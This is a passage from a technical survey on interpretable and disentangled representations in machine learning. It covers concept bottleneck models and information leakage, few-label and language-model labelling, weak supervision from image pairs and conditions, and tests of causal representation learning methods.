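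They tested this on artificial mixtures of 15 and 25 factors. The average MCC was between 0.92 and 0.97 for Laplace factors, compared with 0.42 to 0.51 for Gaussian ones. The Laplace scores are credible because the factors were independent and there were 5,000 samples for at most 25 variables. On daily returns of 15 companies' shares, where nobody knows the true factors, the factors learned in ten training runs matched with an average MCC of 0.87, compared with 0.52 under a Gaussian assumption. This shows the stability that Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, but it does not show that the learned factors are the true ones.

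The result is weaker in practice than in theory. The theorem also covers a truncated Laplace distribution, but in the experiments the MCC for such factors was below 0.5. Manring and Huang had predicted this, because on a bounded range a flexible analytic network can approximate a non-analytic function, including the rotated-Gaussian map, arbitrarily closely. Many factors in images are bounded, such as the position of a cube that has to stay within the frame. Manring and Huang conclude that even with flexible networks, one still needs to know something substantive about the generator.

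## How many human labels does it take to get interpretable variables?

The impossibility theorem applies to methods that receive only images, so a direct way around it is to have people label images with the values of the true variables. But labelling takes time, and medical images need an expert to label them, so researchers have tried to use fewer labels or replace them with other information. The table is ordered from the most human input to the least.

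| Supervision | What a person supplies | Where the variables' names come from |
|---|---|---|
| Every concept labelled | A list of concepts, and the value of each one in every training example | The list |
| A few labels | The same list, with values for a small share of the examples | The list |
| Labels written by a language model | The names of the classes, prompts that ask for concepts, and rules for filtering the replies | The language model |
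| Task labels only | The right answer for each example, such as a bird's species | Inspection after training |
| Weak signals | Facts that link examples, such as which images share a factor or which came first | Inspection after training |
| Structural assumptions | A claim about how the variables act, such as that different objects affect different pixels | Inspection after training |
| Nothing | Raw data and a general-purpose network | Inspection after training |

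Only the first four rows involve labels.

### Every concept labelled

The standard design for the top row is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older idea, in which a network first predicts named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. One task was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. Radiologists use the ten concepts, which include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, when they assign the grade.

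The model works in two steps.

1. A first network $g$ takes the X-ray $x$ and outputs one predicted value per concept, $\hat c = g(x)$.
2. A second network $f$ takes these ten values, and nothing else, and outputs the predicted grade $\hat y = f(\hat c)$.

Each training example consists of an image $x$, its true concept values $c$ and the true answer $y$. Joint training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

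where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers and $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of the $j$-th concept. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. Koh and colleagues also tried training the two networks one after the other, and training $f$ separately on the true concept values.

A person can correct the model while using it. Suppose it reports a bone spur, but the radiologist sees that it is a flaw in the image. She changes that one value and reruns the second network, which gives a new grade. To test this, Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by copying true values from the data set. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error of the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

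The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On X-rays, the joint model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.42 against 0.44). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, it misidentified 20% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training with concept labels also made the variables match the concepts more closely. When the researchers trained an ordinary network on the grades alone and then searched its internal activity for the ten concepts, the average concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 in the bottleneck models.

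Corrections do not always help. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, which put too much weight on the answer, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse, because the second network had adapted to variables that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

This takes many labels. The X-ray data contain 36,369 examples with ten concepts each, or more than 360,000 values. The bird labels were so noisy that the researchers replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They acknowledge that this makes their correction results for birds optimistic, since birds of the same species differ and experts make mistakes.

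### Concepts that carry more than their names

Even with every concept labelled, a concept variable can contain extra information that the second network uses to predict the answer. This is called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. A model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but the data contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model given only these true values would get 50% right by guessing, but the trained model got 69% right.

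The extra accuracy came from the probabilities that the first network outputs for each concept. The probability for "is a four", for example, depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A nine might get 0.03 and a zero 0.001. Both values mean "no", but the second network can use the difference to learn something about which digit the image shows.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's variable for it, $Y$ the answer and $I$ the mutual information. Task leakage means that

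$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the digit example the right-hand side is zero, because a concept whose value never changes carries no information. Leakage between concepts means that $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. For example, the variable for bone spurs may carry more information about the joint space than the presence of spurs does.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The third quantity decides the answer whenever those two disagree. Predicting the answer from the true values of the two concepts therefore gives an AUC (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of at most 0.875. The model scored 0.999 because its two concept variables also encoded information about the third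 quantity.

A reader who trusts the variables' names will misunderstand such a model. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if the predicted probability of "increased tremors" strongly affects a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, tremors and the disease may not be strongly correlated in the data.

They tested three remedies, and none fully worked. The first is to train the concept network before training on the task, but the digit model was trained this way and still had the problem. The second is to add spare variables without labels to capture whatever the named concepts miss. In the experiment with three quantities, the spare variable did not reliably capture the missing one, and it sometimes contained information about the others. The third is to force the concept variables to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on one another, and each concept could still be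 predicted from the other concepts' variables.

Rounding every concept to yes or no works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back down to about 0.5, the correct level, on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) therefore measures leakage as the information the probabilities add about the answer once the rounded values are known. But a yes-or-no variable can still carry one bit of information about something other than the concept it is named after, and these bits add up. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

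Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. A list of concepts for a real task is nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate. The proposed remedy leaves the leakage in place and adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{int} = \mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the model's middle layer after someone has set every concept to its true value. The term rewards the model for giving the right answer after corrections, so the second network has to use the variables a person can change.

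Espinosa Zarlenga tested a model with only 22 bird concepts and 500 additional variables without labels. With the new term, the model identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and its accuracy rose when someone corrected its concepts. It also used the named concepts much as the leak-free model did. For each species, the five variables with the largest weights included on average 4.3 of the five that the leak-free model relied on most, compared with 2.0 without the new term.

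This is a good argument for such models where accuracy matters most, but a weaker defence of their interpretability, because about 25 percentage points of the accuracy depend on variables that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. Such a model does lack a full account of how to recognise a bird, but it computes its answers from the named concepts alone, so a reader can follow all of its reasoning, including the reasoning behind its mistakes.

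### A few labels

The 2019 study of 12,000 unsupervised models found some well-disentangled ones but no way to identify them without labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) asked how many labels are needed to identify them in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. They trained batches of 36 models with different settings and random seeds, scored each model using 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and compared the ranking with one based on 10,000 fresh images.

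A hundred labelled images were enough for two measures, DCI Disentanglement and the mutual information gap, to rank the models in roughly the right order. The mutual information gap is how much more the best variable reveals about a factor than the second best. A third measure needed more labelled images because it trains a classifier for every factor, and one factor in the car images has 183 possible values. A hundred images are 0.01% of the largest data set and 0.5% of the smallest.

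Imperfect labels were still useful. Sorting each factor into at most five coarse values did no apparent harm, and replacing 10% of the values with random ones did little. Labelling only two of the factors did more harm, though the ranking of models stayed useful. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling many factors roughly over labelling a few precisely. They also report that 100 labels improve the results further when they are used in the training loss rather than only to select a model.

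These results, from more than 52,000 models, are convincing for the images they cover. All four data sets consist of simple images with a short, complete list of factors whose true values the researchers could look up. Someone labeling street photographs would first have to decide what the factors are.

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) studies scenes with several objects. Its main data set, CLEVR, contains computer-generated images of up to ten simple solids. The model is a VAE with ten slots that compete for parts of the image. Each slot has separate sections for the object's position, shape, colour, size and material, and for whether there is an object. The model learns to reconstruct all the images. The labelled images also train these sections, after an algorithm pairs each slot with the object it matches best.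 The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Images labelled | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 84 | 71 | 22 |
| 5% | 96 | 90 | 81 | 44 |
| 15% | 97 | 94 | 84 | 79 |
| 25% | 98 | 94 | 84 | 82 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 93 | 91 |

One per cent of the 70,000 images is 700 images. Each image shows several objects, and each object has several properties, so those 700 images contain thousands of individual labels.

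Tiwari and colleagues conclude that structural properties such as size and shape need few labels and surface properties such as colour need many. But material is a surface property, and the model predicted it well from 1% of the labels. A simpler explanation is the number of possible values for each property. CLEVR has two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours, so guessing would be right about 50%, 50%, 33% and 13% of the time. Compared with guessing, 88% on size is a good result, but 22% on colour is not much better.

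The number of labels needed also depends on how the variables will be used. Tiwari and colleagues passed the predictions to a program that searches for logical rules. With 1% of the labels, the program could find the rule "contains a yellow sphere". It needed about 25% to find "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", and 75% to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube". Rules of this kind require several predictions to be right at once. If colour predictions are right 22% of the time and the errors are independent, two colours will both be right only about 5% of the time.

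The researchers also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, using 1% of the labels. On images from the same collection as the training data, it classified 66% correctly, compared with 82% for DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. On a second collection, it classified 75% correctly, compared with just under 70% for DINOv2. This advantage may not be robust, because DINOv2 was ahead on both collections with 15% of the labels.

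Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, used a few labels to tie a concept to a direction in the space of codes that they chose before training. They labelled about 83 of 96,064 training samples, or just under 0.09%, as "red" and pulled the codes for these samples towards the chosen direction. For a unit-length code $\hat z$ and a unit-length direction $\hat v$, the penalty is $1 - \hat z \cdot \hat v$, which is zero when the two coincide. Another penalty keeps codes from crowding together, and training determines where the other colours go. In some experiments they also labelled about 108 samples as "vibrant" and pulled these towards a plane that contains the red direction.

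Because researchers know in advance where the model represents "red", they can remove it without searching for it. In a model trained with both kinds of label, Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the part of each code that lay along the red direction. The model could no longer reproduce red, but it reproduced lime, purple and grey as before. Permanently deleting the corresponding weights also removed cyan. Adding a penalty that kept other colours out of that dimension prevented this.

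The experiment shows that a few labels can determine where a concept ends up, but it provides little evidence about unstructured data. Each input is a single colour given as three numbers, one of which is already the amount of red. The authors have not tested language or larger models, and they expect that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labels. The percentage of labelled samples is not very informative, because adding unlabelled samples can make it arbitrarily small. The number of labelled examples is a better measure of the work involved, and for "red" it was close to the 100 that Locatello and colleagues used.

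### Labels written by a language model

Another way to save work is to have other models do the labelling. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to rate every training image against every concept listed.

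Training has two stages, and neither requires people to label concepts in images. For each concept, the first stage finds a weighted sum of an existing network's features that rises and falls with CLIP's ratings. The second predicts the class from these concept values, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class so that people can read them. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a model with 4,505 concepts reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network.

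People still made many of the decisions. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the prompts, each with two examples of good answers. They deleted concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name or to one another, and concepts that CLIP hardly found in the images. They also chose by hand the cut-off below which a learned variable did not count as interpretable. Recent methods follow the same pattern. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) asks GPT-4 two of the same questions and applies similar filters. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an object detector to mark which concepts appear in each image.

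The human input therefore now comes from text. The concepts come from a language model that learned from human writing, and the ratings come from a network that learned to match images with human descriptions. This saves much work on each new project, because the same text can be used for all of them. But no expert looks at each image, as one would when labeling X-rays, so the ratings may be wrong without anyone noticing.

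*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens by comparing the labels of three vision-language models with existing reference labels. It uses precision, the share of reported concepts that are present, and recall, the share of present concepts that the model reports.

| Images | Best annotator | Precision | Recall |
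|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 97% | 90% |
| Celebrity faces | LLaVA | 69% | 67% |
| Simple 3D shapes | CLIP | 32% | 30% |

The worst results were for the simplest concepts, the shapes and colours of computer-generated objects. Debole and colleagues doubt that the models had failed to learn what "red" means, and suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data. They also found models that gave the right answers from poor concepts, so high accuracy on the task doesn't show that the labels are good. The annotators were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to do better. Still, these results are a reason to check a sample of machine-written labels by hand, especially for unusual images.

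### Task labels only

Some models are trained only on the answers and learn their own concepts. An early example is the self-explaining neural network, in which one part extracts concepts, another gives each concept a weight, and the answer is the weighted sum. In the X-ray study, Koh and colleagues searched such a model for the radiologists' ten concepts. The error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, so encouraging the model to have simple concepts did not lead it to the ones doctors use.

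De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, report better results with a model that must also reconstruct the image. It treats each concept as a switch that is on or off, and training maximises

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x \mid c)] + \mathbb E_q[\log p(y \mid c)] - D_{KL}\big(q(c \mid x),\, p(c)\big).$$

This is the VAE loss with its sign reversed and a new middle term, which rewards concepts $c$ that predict the answer $y$. The last term keeps each concept active in only a set fraction of the images. The features come from a fixed, pretrained network, so the concepts also depend on what went into its training.

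De Santis and colleagues checked the concepts in two ways, one of which used human labels where a data set had them. They matched each learned concept to the label it fitted best and computed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The scores ranged from 0.55 for birds to 0.88 for handwritten digits, and were as good as or better than those of the label-free model that relies on CLIP. Because this check uses human labels after training, it can't be run on data sets without labels, which most need a method of this kind.

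The second check was a study with 72 people, who answered 18 questions each. Some questions showed images that strongly activated one concept and asked which further image belonged with them. Others asked people to spot the image that did not belong, or to name the concept. Participants were up to 25% better at spotting the image that did not belong, and up to 64% better at choosing the one that did, with these concepts than with those of BotCL, an earlier method. They also agreed more closely on names.

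This is good evidence that the images in each set had something in common that people could see, but it does not establish that the model uses the same thing. The people saw only images that activated a concept strongly, and a concept whose strongest examples are all flowers may also respond weakly to something else. The design also builds in leakage, because behind each switch is a list of more detailed numbers that have no clear names, even if the switch has one. A concept for "vehicle" can therefore also record colour and size, and these numbers determine how much the concept counts towards the answer in each image.

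Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call models of this type "by definition low-trust", because nobody controls which concepts they learn. That seems too strong, since tests like these can give people some reason to trust a concept after training. But the tests also take human effort, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to inspect the concepts by hand.

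## Can pairs, time and interventions take the place of labels?

A label records the value of one factor in one image. Facts about how images relate to one another are often easier to get. For example, we may know that two photographs show the same cube under different lamps, that one video frame directly follows another, or that somebody moved the sphere between two shots. These facts need not name a variable or give its value, but they can still rule out many of the sets of variables that are consistent with the images alone.

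### Two images that differ in one factor

Consider again an object's size $s$ and brightness $b$, and the mixtures $u = (s-b)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (s+b)/\sqrt2$. The mixtures fit a set of separate images exactly as well as $s$ and $b$ do. Suppose someone photographs an object, turns up the lamp and photographs it again.

| | $s$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
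| Second image | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Change | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Describing the difference takes one change in the true variables but two in the mixtures. The same is true when only the size changes, so a model that has to describe every such pair by changing a single variable cannot use $u$ and $v$. This works only if the factors change separately. If size and brightness always rose by equal amounts, $u$ would stay fixed in every pair, and the mixtures would look like the better description.

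*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a theorem and a training method. In its model, the first image has $d$ independent factors. The second keeps some of them and has new random values for the other $k$, and the learner doesn't know which ones changed. Given unlimited pairs and the true value of $k$, every model that matches the distribution of the pairs recovers the factors, up to reordering and a reversible rescaling of each.

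The theorem assumes a smooth, invertible generator and that, for each factor, two pairs can occur in which it is the only factor unchanged in both. With ten factors, this is possible only if at least five change at once, because two sets of six factors out of ten always share at least two. In the experiments, however, the method worked best when few factors changed. The condition as worded is probably stricter than necessary, since comparing more than two pairs could also isolate a factor.

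The training method is a small change to the beta-VAE.

1. The encoder returns a range of plausible values for every variable, for each of the two images.
2. For each variable $i$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta_i$ measures how far apart the two ranges are.
3. Variables with $\delta_i$ below the midpoint $\tau = \frac12(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i)$ count as unchanged.
4. For each unchanged variable, an average of the two ranges replaces both.
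5. The decoder redraws both images, and training minimises the usual loss on both.

If three variables have divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the midpoint is 2.1, so the method averages the first two and leaves the third unchanged. An averaged variable carries the same information for both images, so the decoder can reconstruct them correctly only if the remaining variables encode their differences. The midpoint rule removes the need to know $k$, but it gives wrong answers if every factor has changed.

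Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs had consistently higher disentanglement scores and stayed competitive even when the researchers used labels to choose the best unsupervised models. The 2019 study had found no way to recognise a good model without labels, but here the reconstruction loss on the pairs was good enough for choosing one. An older method that needs the changed factors as input did worse when the researchers specified only one and others had changed too.

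This is convincing evidence for pairs like those in the experiments, but the researchers made those pairs by randomly redrawing one or more factors in data sets whose factors they knew. Even the robot pairs were not consecutive frames of a video. In a video, the changes would not be independent, because the arm's shadow moves whenever the arm does and a cube moves mostly while the gripper is holding it.

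### What each kind of pair guarantees

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. A learned variable is consistent with size if holding it fixed also holds the object's size fixed, however the other variables change. It is restricted to size if changing it alone changes only the size. A variable disentangles size if it has both properties.

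A learned variable can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model learns $z_1 = s$ and $z_2 = b - s$, where $s$ is size and $b$ is brightness. The decoder then computes size as $z_1$ and brightness as $z_1 + z_2$. Holding $z_1$ fixed holds size fixed, so $z_1$ is consistent with size. But raising $z_1$ while $z_2$ stays fixed also raises brightness, so $z_1$ is not restricted to size. Changing $z_2$ alone affects only brightness, so $z_2$ is restricted to brightness, but it is not consistent with brightness because changing $z_1$ can still change brightness while $z_2$ is fixed.

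Shu and colleagues proved which property each kind of weak signal guarantees for a chosen factor if the model matches the joint distribution of the data and the signal.

| Signal about size | What a person supplies | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for this factor only | The size in each image | Consistency |
| Share pairing | Pairs of images with the same size, where everything else may differ | Consistency |
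| Change pairing | Pairs of images that differ only in size | Restrictiveness |
| Rank pairing | Which of two images shows the larger object | Consistency |

Correct size labels for every image don't guarantee that a model disentangles size. A model with $z_1 = s$ and $z_2 = b - s$, where $s$ is size and $b$ is brightness, reproduces all the images and labels, but increasing $z_1$ while holding $z_2$ fixed makes the object both larger and brighter.

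The guarantees can be combined. If a model is consistent for size and shape as a block, and for shape and colour as a block, it is also consistent for shape alone. The same rule holds for restrictiveness, so someone who can't change one factor at a time can combine data sets in which different groups of factors change. The model is fully disentangled if every factor has a consistent variable, or if every factor has a restricted one.

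To test this, Shu and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Models trained with one signal for one factor generally had the property the theory predicted. Across 864 such models, consistency and restrictiveness were also strongly correlated. The theory does not require this, so the networks must have an inductive bias that tends to supply the property the signal does not guarantee. Shu and colleagues suspect that the correlation led many researchers to believe that sharing or labelling a factor was enough to disentangle it. They leave the cause of the correlation open.

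### Conditions and time

Pairs need two images with something in common. Another family of methods uses images one at a time, along with an extra observed fact $a$ about each, such as the hour or the place where someone took it. Researchers call $a$ an auxiliary variable. The main assumption is that the factors are independent of one another once $a$ is known:

$$p(z \mid a) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid a).$$

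To see why this helps, suppose that size and brightness are independent Gaussian variables within each hour. The covariance of the mixtures is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u, v) = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{Var}(s) - \mathrm{Var}(b)\big).$$

In the morning both variances are 1, so the covariance is zero and the rotation can't be detected. In the afternoon the variance of size rises to 4, while the variance of brightness is still 1. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ is now 1.5, which violates the formula and shows that they are mixtures. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would still be zero, so the conditions have to affect different factors differently.

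A curved generator allows many more rivals than rotations, but comparing conditions still works, because the generator is the same in all of them. For any image $x$ with factors $z$,

$$\log p(x \mid a_1) - \log p(x \mid a_0) = \sum_i \big[\log p(z_i \mid a_1) - \log p(z_i \mid a_0)\big].$$

The generator stretches some regions of the factor space and squeezes others, which affects how probable each image is. This effect is the same under both conditions, so it cancels, leaving a sum of terms that each involve a single factor.

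Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, uses this difference to train an ordinary classifier. It cuts a long recording into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each moment came from. To do this well, the network has to learn how the probability of an observation differs between segments. Its last hidden layer then contains functions of the individual sources, mixed only linearly, and linear ICA can separate them. If the sources are Gaussian and only their variances change between segments, these functions are the squares of the sources, so the method loses their signs.

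In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues built the same assumption into their identifiable VAE, which replaces the fixed prior $\sigma$ with one that depends on the condition $a$. The first term of the loss becomes $D_{KL}(e(x),\, p(z \mid a))$. In their theorem, "vary enough" means that if $a$ controls $m$ parameters of each of $n$ factors, there must be $nm + 1$ conditions whose parameters differ in linearly independent ways. For example, two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both vary need five conditions.

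For video, the past can serve as the auxiliary variable. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* describes a prior for the current frame that depends on the variables in earlier frames, so that the factors need to be independent only given that past. This assumption fails when factors affect each other within a single frame. When a person walks, for example, the position of one joint limits the position of an adjacent joint at the same instant, and a model can predict the next frame well with variables that mix the two positions.

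### Latent variables that cause one another

Causal representation learning drops the assumption that the latent variables are independent. The variables form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable depends on its direct causes, called its parents, and some noise. The goal is to learn both the variables and the arrows. The extra information this requires usually comes from interventions, or from environments in which some of the mechanisms differ. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its parents. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its parents without removing their influence. Soft interventions are common in genetics, where techniques such as RNA interference alter a gene's activity without fully controlling it.

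How much we can recover depends on this difference. Suppose a camera films the ground outside a house, and rain $r$ makes the ground wet, with $w = 2r + \text{noise}$. A rival model could replace wetness with $w' = w + r$. Since $w' = 3r + \text{noise}$, this could also be a variable caused by rain. If someone lays gravel that halves the effect of rain, then $w = r + \text{noise}$ and $w' = 2r + \text{noise}$, and both could still be variables caused by rain. But if someone puts up a roof and wets the ground with a hose, $w$ no longer depends on rain while $w'$ still does, so only this hard intervention shows that $w'$ is a mixture of wetness and rain.

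*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares what earlier theorems recover from soft interventions. The table gives some of these results, with the paper's own in the last row. The first row adds hard interventions, which *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* notes leave the order and scale of the variables undetermined even in the fully linear case.

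| Interventions | Links between latent variables | Generator | What a learned variable may mix in | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one variable at a time | Linear | Linear | Nothing | Complete |
| Soft, one variable at a time | Linear | Linear | Its direct and indirect causes | Which variables are upstream of which |
| Soft, one at a time, known which share a target | Any | Any | Its surrounding parents | Complete |
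| Any, on one or several variables, unknown targets | Any | Any | Certain neighbours | Links without all the directions |
| Any, on one or several variables, unknown targets | Nonlinear, with added Gaussian noise | Any | Its surrounding parents | Complete |

A surrounding parent of a variable is a parent that also directly causes all of that variable's effects. If wetness in the example has no effects, rain counts as a surrounding parent of wetness, and the mixture $w'$ remains possible. If wetness makes the ground slippery, slipperiness depends on $w = w' - r$. A model with $w'$ would then need an extra arrow from rain to slipperiness, so a search for the graph with the fewest arrows rules it out.

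Ng and colleagues recover the directions of the arrows by looking for variables with no effects. Such a variable appears in the log-density only through a term like $-(z_i - f(\text{parents}))^2/2\sigma^2$, so the second derivative of the log-density with respect to $z_i$ is constant. If a variable does have effects and its influence on them is curved, this derivative generally varies. The method relies on that difference, so the influences cannot be linear in every environment. It finds a variable without effects, identifies its parents, sets it aside and repeats.

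The price is the number of environments. In the linear setting, one hard intervention per latent variable is sufficient. For an arbitrary smooth generator, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2023 that two different hard interventions per variable suffice, if it is known which two belong together. The theorem of Ng and colleagues needs at least

$$3n + 3E + T - 2S + 1$$

environments, where $n$ is the number of variables and $S$ the number of variables without effects. $E$ and $T$ count the links and triangles in the undirected graph that also joins any two causes of the same effect. For two causes with one common effect, this comes to 18 environments for three variables. Their experiments use simulated data with three latent variables, so it is unclear how the method would cope with dozens.

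Researchers need far fewer environments when they observe the causal variables directly. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) examines, for linear models, whether the number needed can still grow only logarithmically with the number of variables when the variables are hidden and the intervention targets are unknown. It also notes that each additional environment strengthens identifiability but makes the data more expensive to collect.

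Variables with a few discrete values may need no interventions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* proves that data from a single environment determine such variables for almost all settings of the model's parameters, under conditions on which latent variables influence which observations. The proof first shows that any other model that fits the data equally well can only rename the latent states. For example, two yes-or-no variables have four joint states, which can be renamed in 24 ways. Of these renamings, 16 mix the variables, and they are excluded by the condition that no variable may influence every observation that another influences. Six of the remaining eight reverse the meaning of "yes" for at least one variable, and they are excluded by assuming that a "yes" pushes observations in a known direction.

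These conditions make sense for school tests, where the hidden variables are skills and each question needs only some of them. They are harder to meet in photographs. A lamp that brightens every pixel affects all the pixels that the cube affects, which breaks the condition on the design. The causal graph also remains partly undetermined, because data from one environment cannot always show the direction of an arrow, and never can when the graph has only two variables and they are statistically dependent.

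### An agent that acts

An agent that acts can produce its own interventions. A robot that pushes a cube can record the images before and after the push, along with the command it sent, so no person has to pair the images or describe the change.

However, the command identifies a motor, not a variable in the scene. One push changes the arm's angles, the positions of the cube and its shadow, and perhaps the position of the sphere behind the cube. CITRIS, a method for sequences (Lippe and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem by assuming that we know which variables were intervened on at each step. BISCUIT (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need this information. It assumes that each variable has two mechanisms, one for when the agent interacts with it and one for when the agent does not, and infers from the actions which one applies.

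Using an agent's actions in place of labels suits switches, doors and movable objects. It does not help with variables that the agent cannot affect, such as the weather, or with two variables that respond to exactly the same actions. An agent could reduce the second problem by choosing new actions that affect only one of them. Locatello and colleagues named an interactive version of their pair method as future work.

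### A test with real light

Most tests of these methods use simulated data that follow the methods' own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical apparatus, a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. The researchers set the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, so they know the true values of all five variables behind every image. A network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

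They tried one method from each of three families.

- **Interventions.** The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 10,000 images from each of six environments, with the interventions that its theory requires. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.29. The learned causal graph was 7.6 edits away from the true one on average, although five variables have only ten possible links, and it came out very differently in each of five runs.
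- **Several views.** A method by Yao and colleagues looks for what an image and a set of sensor readings have in common. It recovered the colours of the lamp but failed on the filter angles, even though the sensor readings it was comparing with the images were almost exact copies of those angles.
- **Interventions over time.** CITRIS knew which input had received an intervention at each step. The variables assigned to each input explained only 9% of its variation on average, and variables meant for other inputs often explained far more.

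Gamella and colleagues then replaced the photographs with noise-free images from a simulator. The first method's score rose to 0.89, so noise in the camera and the lamp probably caused its failure. Even 0.89 may overstate its success, because correlations among the inputs can inflate MCC. The other two methods did no better on the simulated images, so noise cannot be the main reason they failed. The researchers suspect that those methods' image encoders failed to pick up some of the variables, but they cannot rule out unsuitable network designs or too little data.

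The test was fair in most respects. The researchers used the original code, searched widely for good settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods. They left out a step that CITRIS originally used to select its models, because it requires the true factors. The causal links between the inputs were also artificial, so the experiment tests only the assumptions about how variables turn into images. Gamella and colleagues corrected some statements about the apparatus and one of the scores after discussions with Locatello and others, but the negative findings still hold.

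Larger simulated tests gave similar results. For *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) rendered about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people, physical processes, robots and traffic, with from three to more than a hundred causal variables per scene. They found that the methods remain hard to apply, especially to visually complex scenes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* used two of these scenes to test how much the results depend on the rest of the training, keeping the causal assumption fixed and varying only the task the network had to solve.

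| Training task | MCC, robot video (57 variables) | MCC, images of a ball on a slope (7 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Contrastive learning trains a network to match views that belong together, such as a stretch of video and what follows it. Contrastive learning did best in both scenes, but 0.36 is a poor score. The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they are little help in choosing a task.

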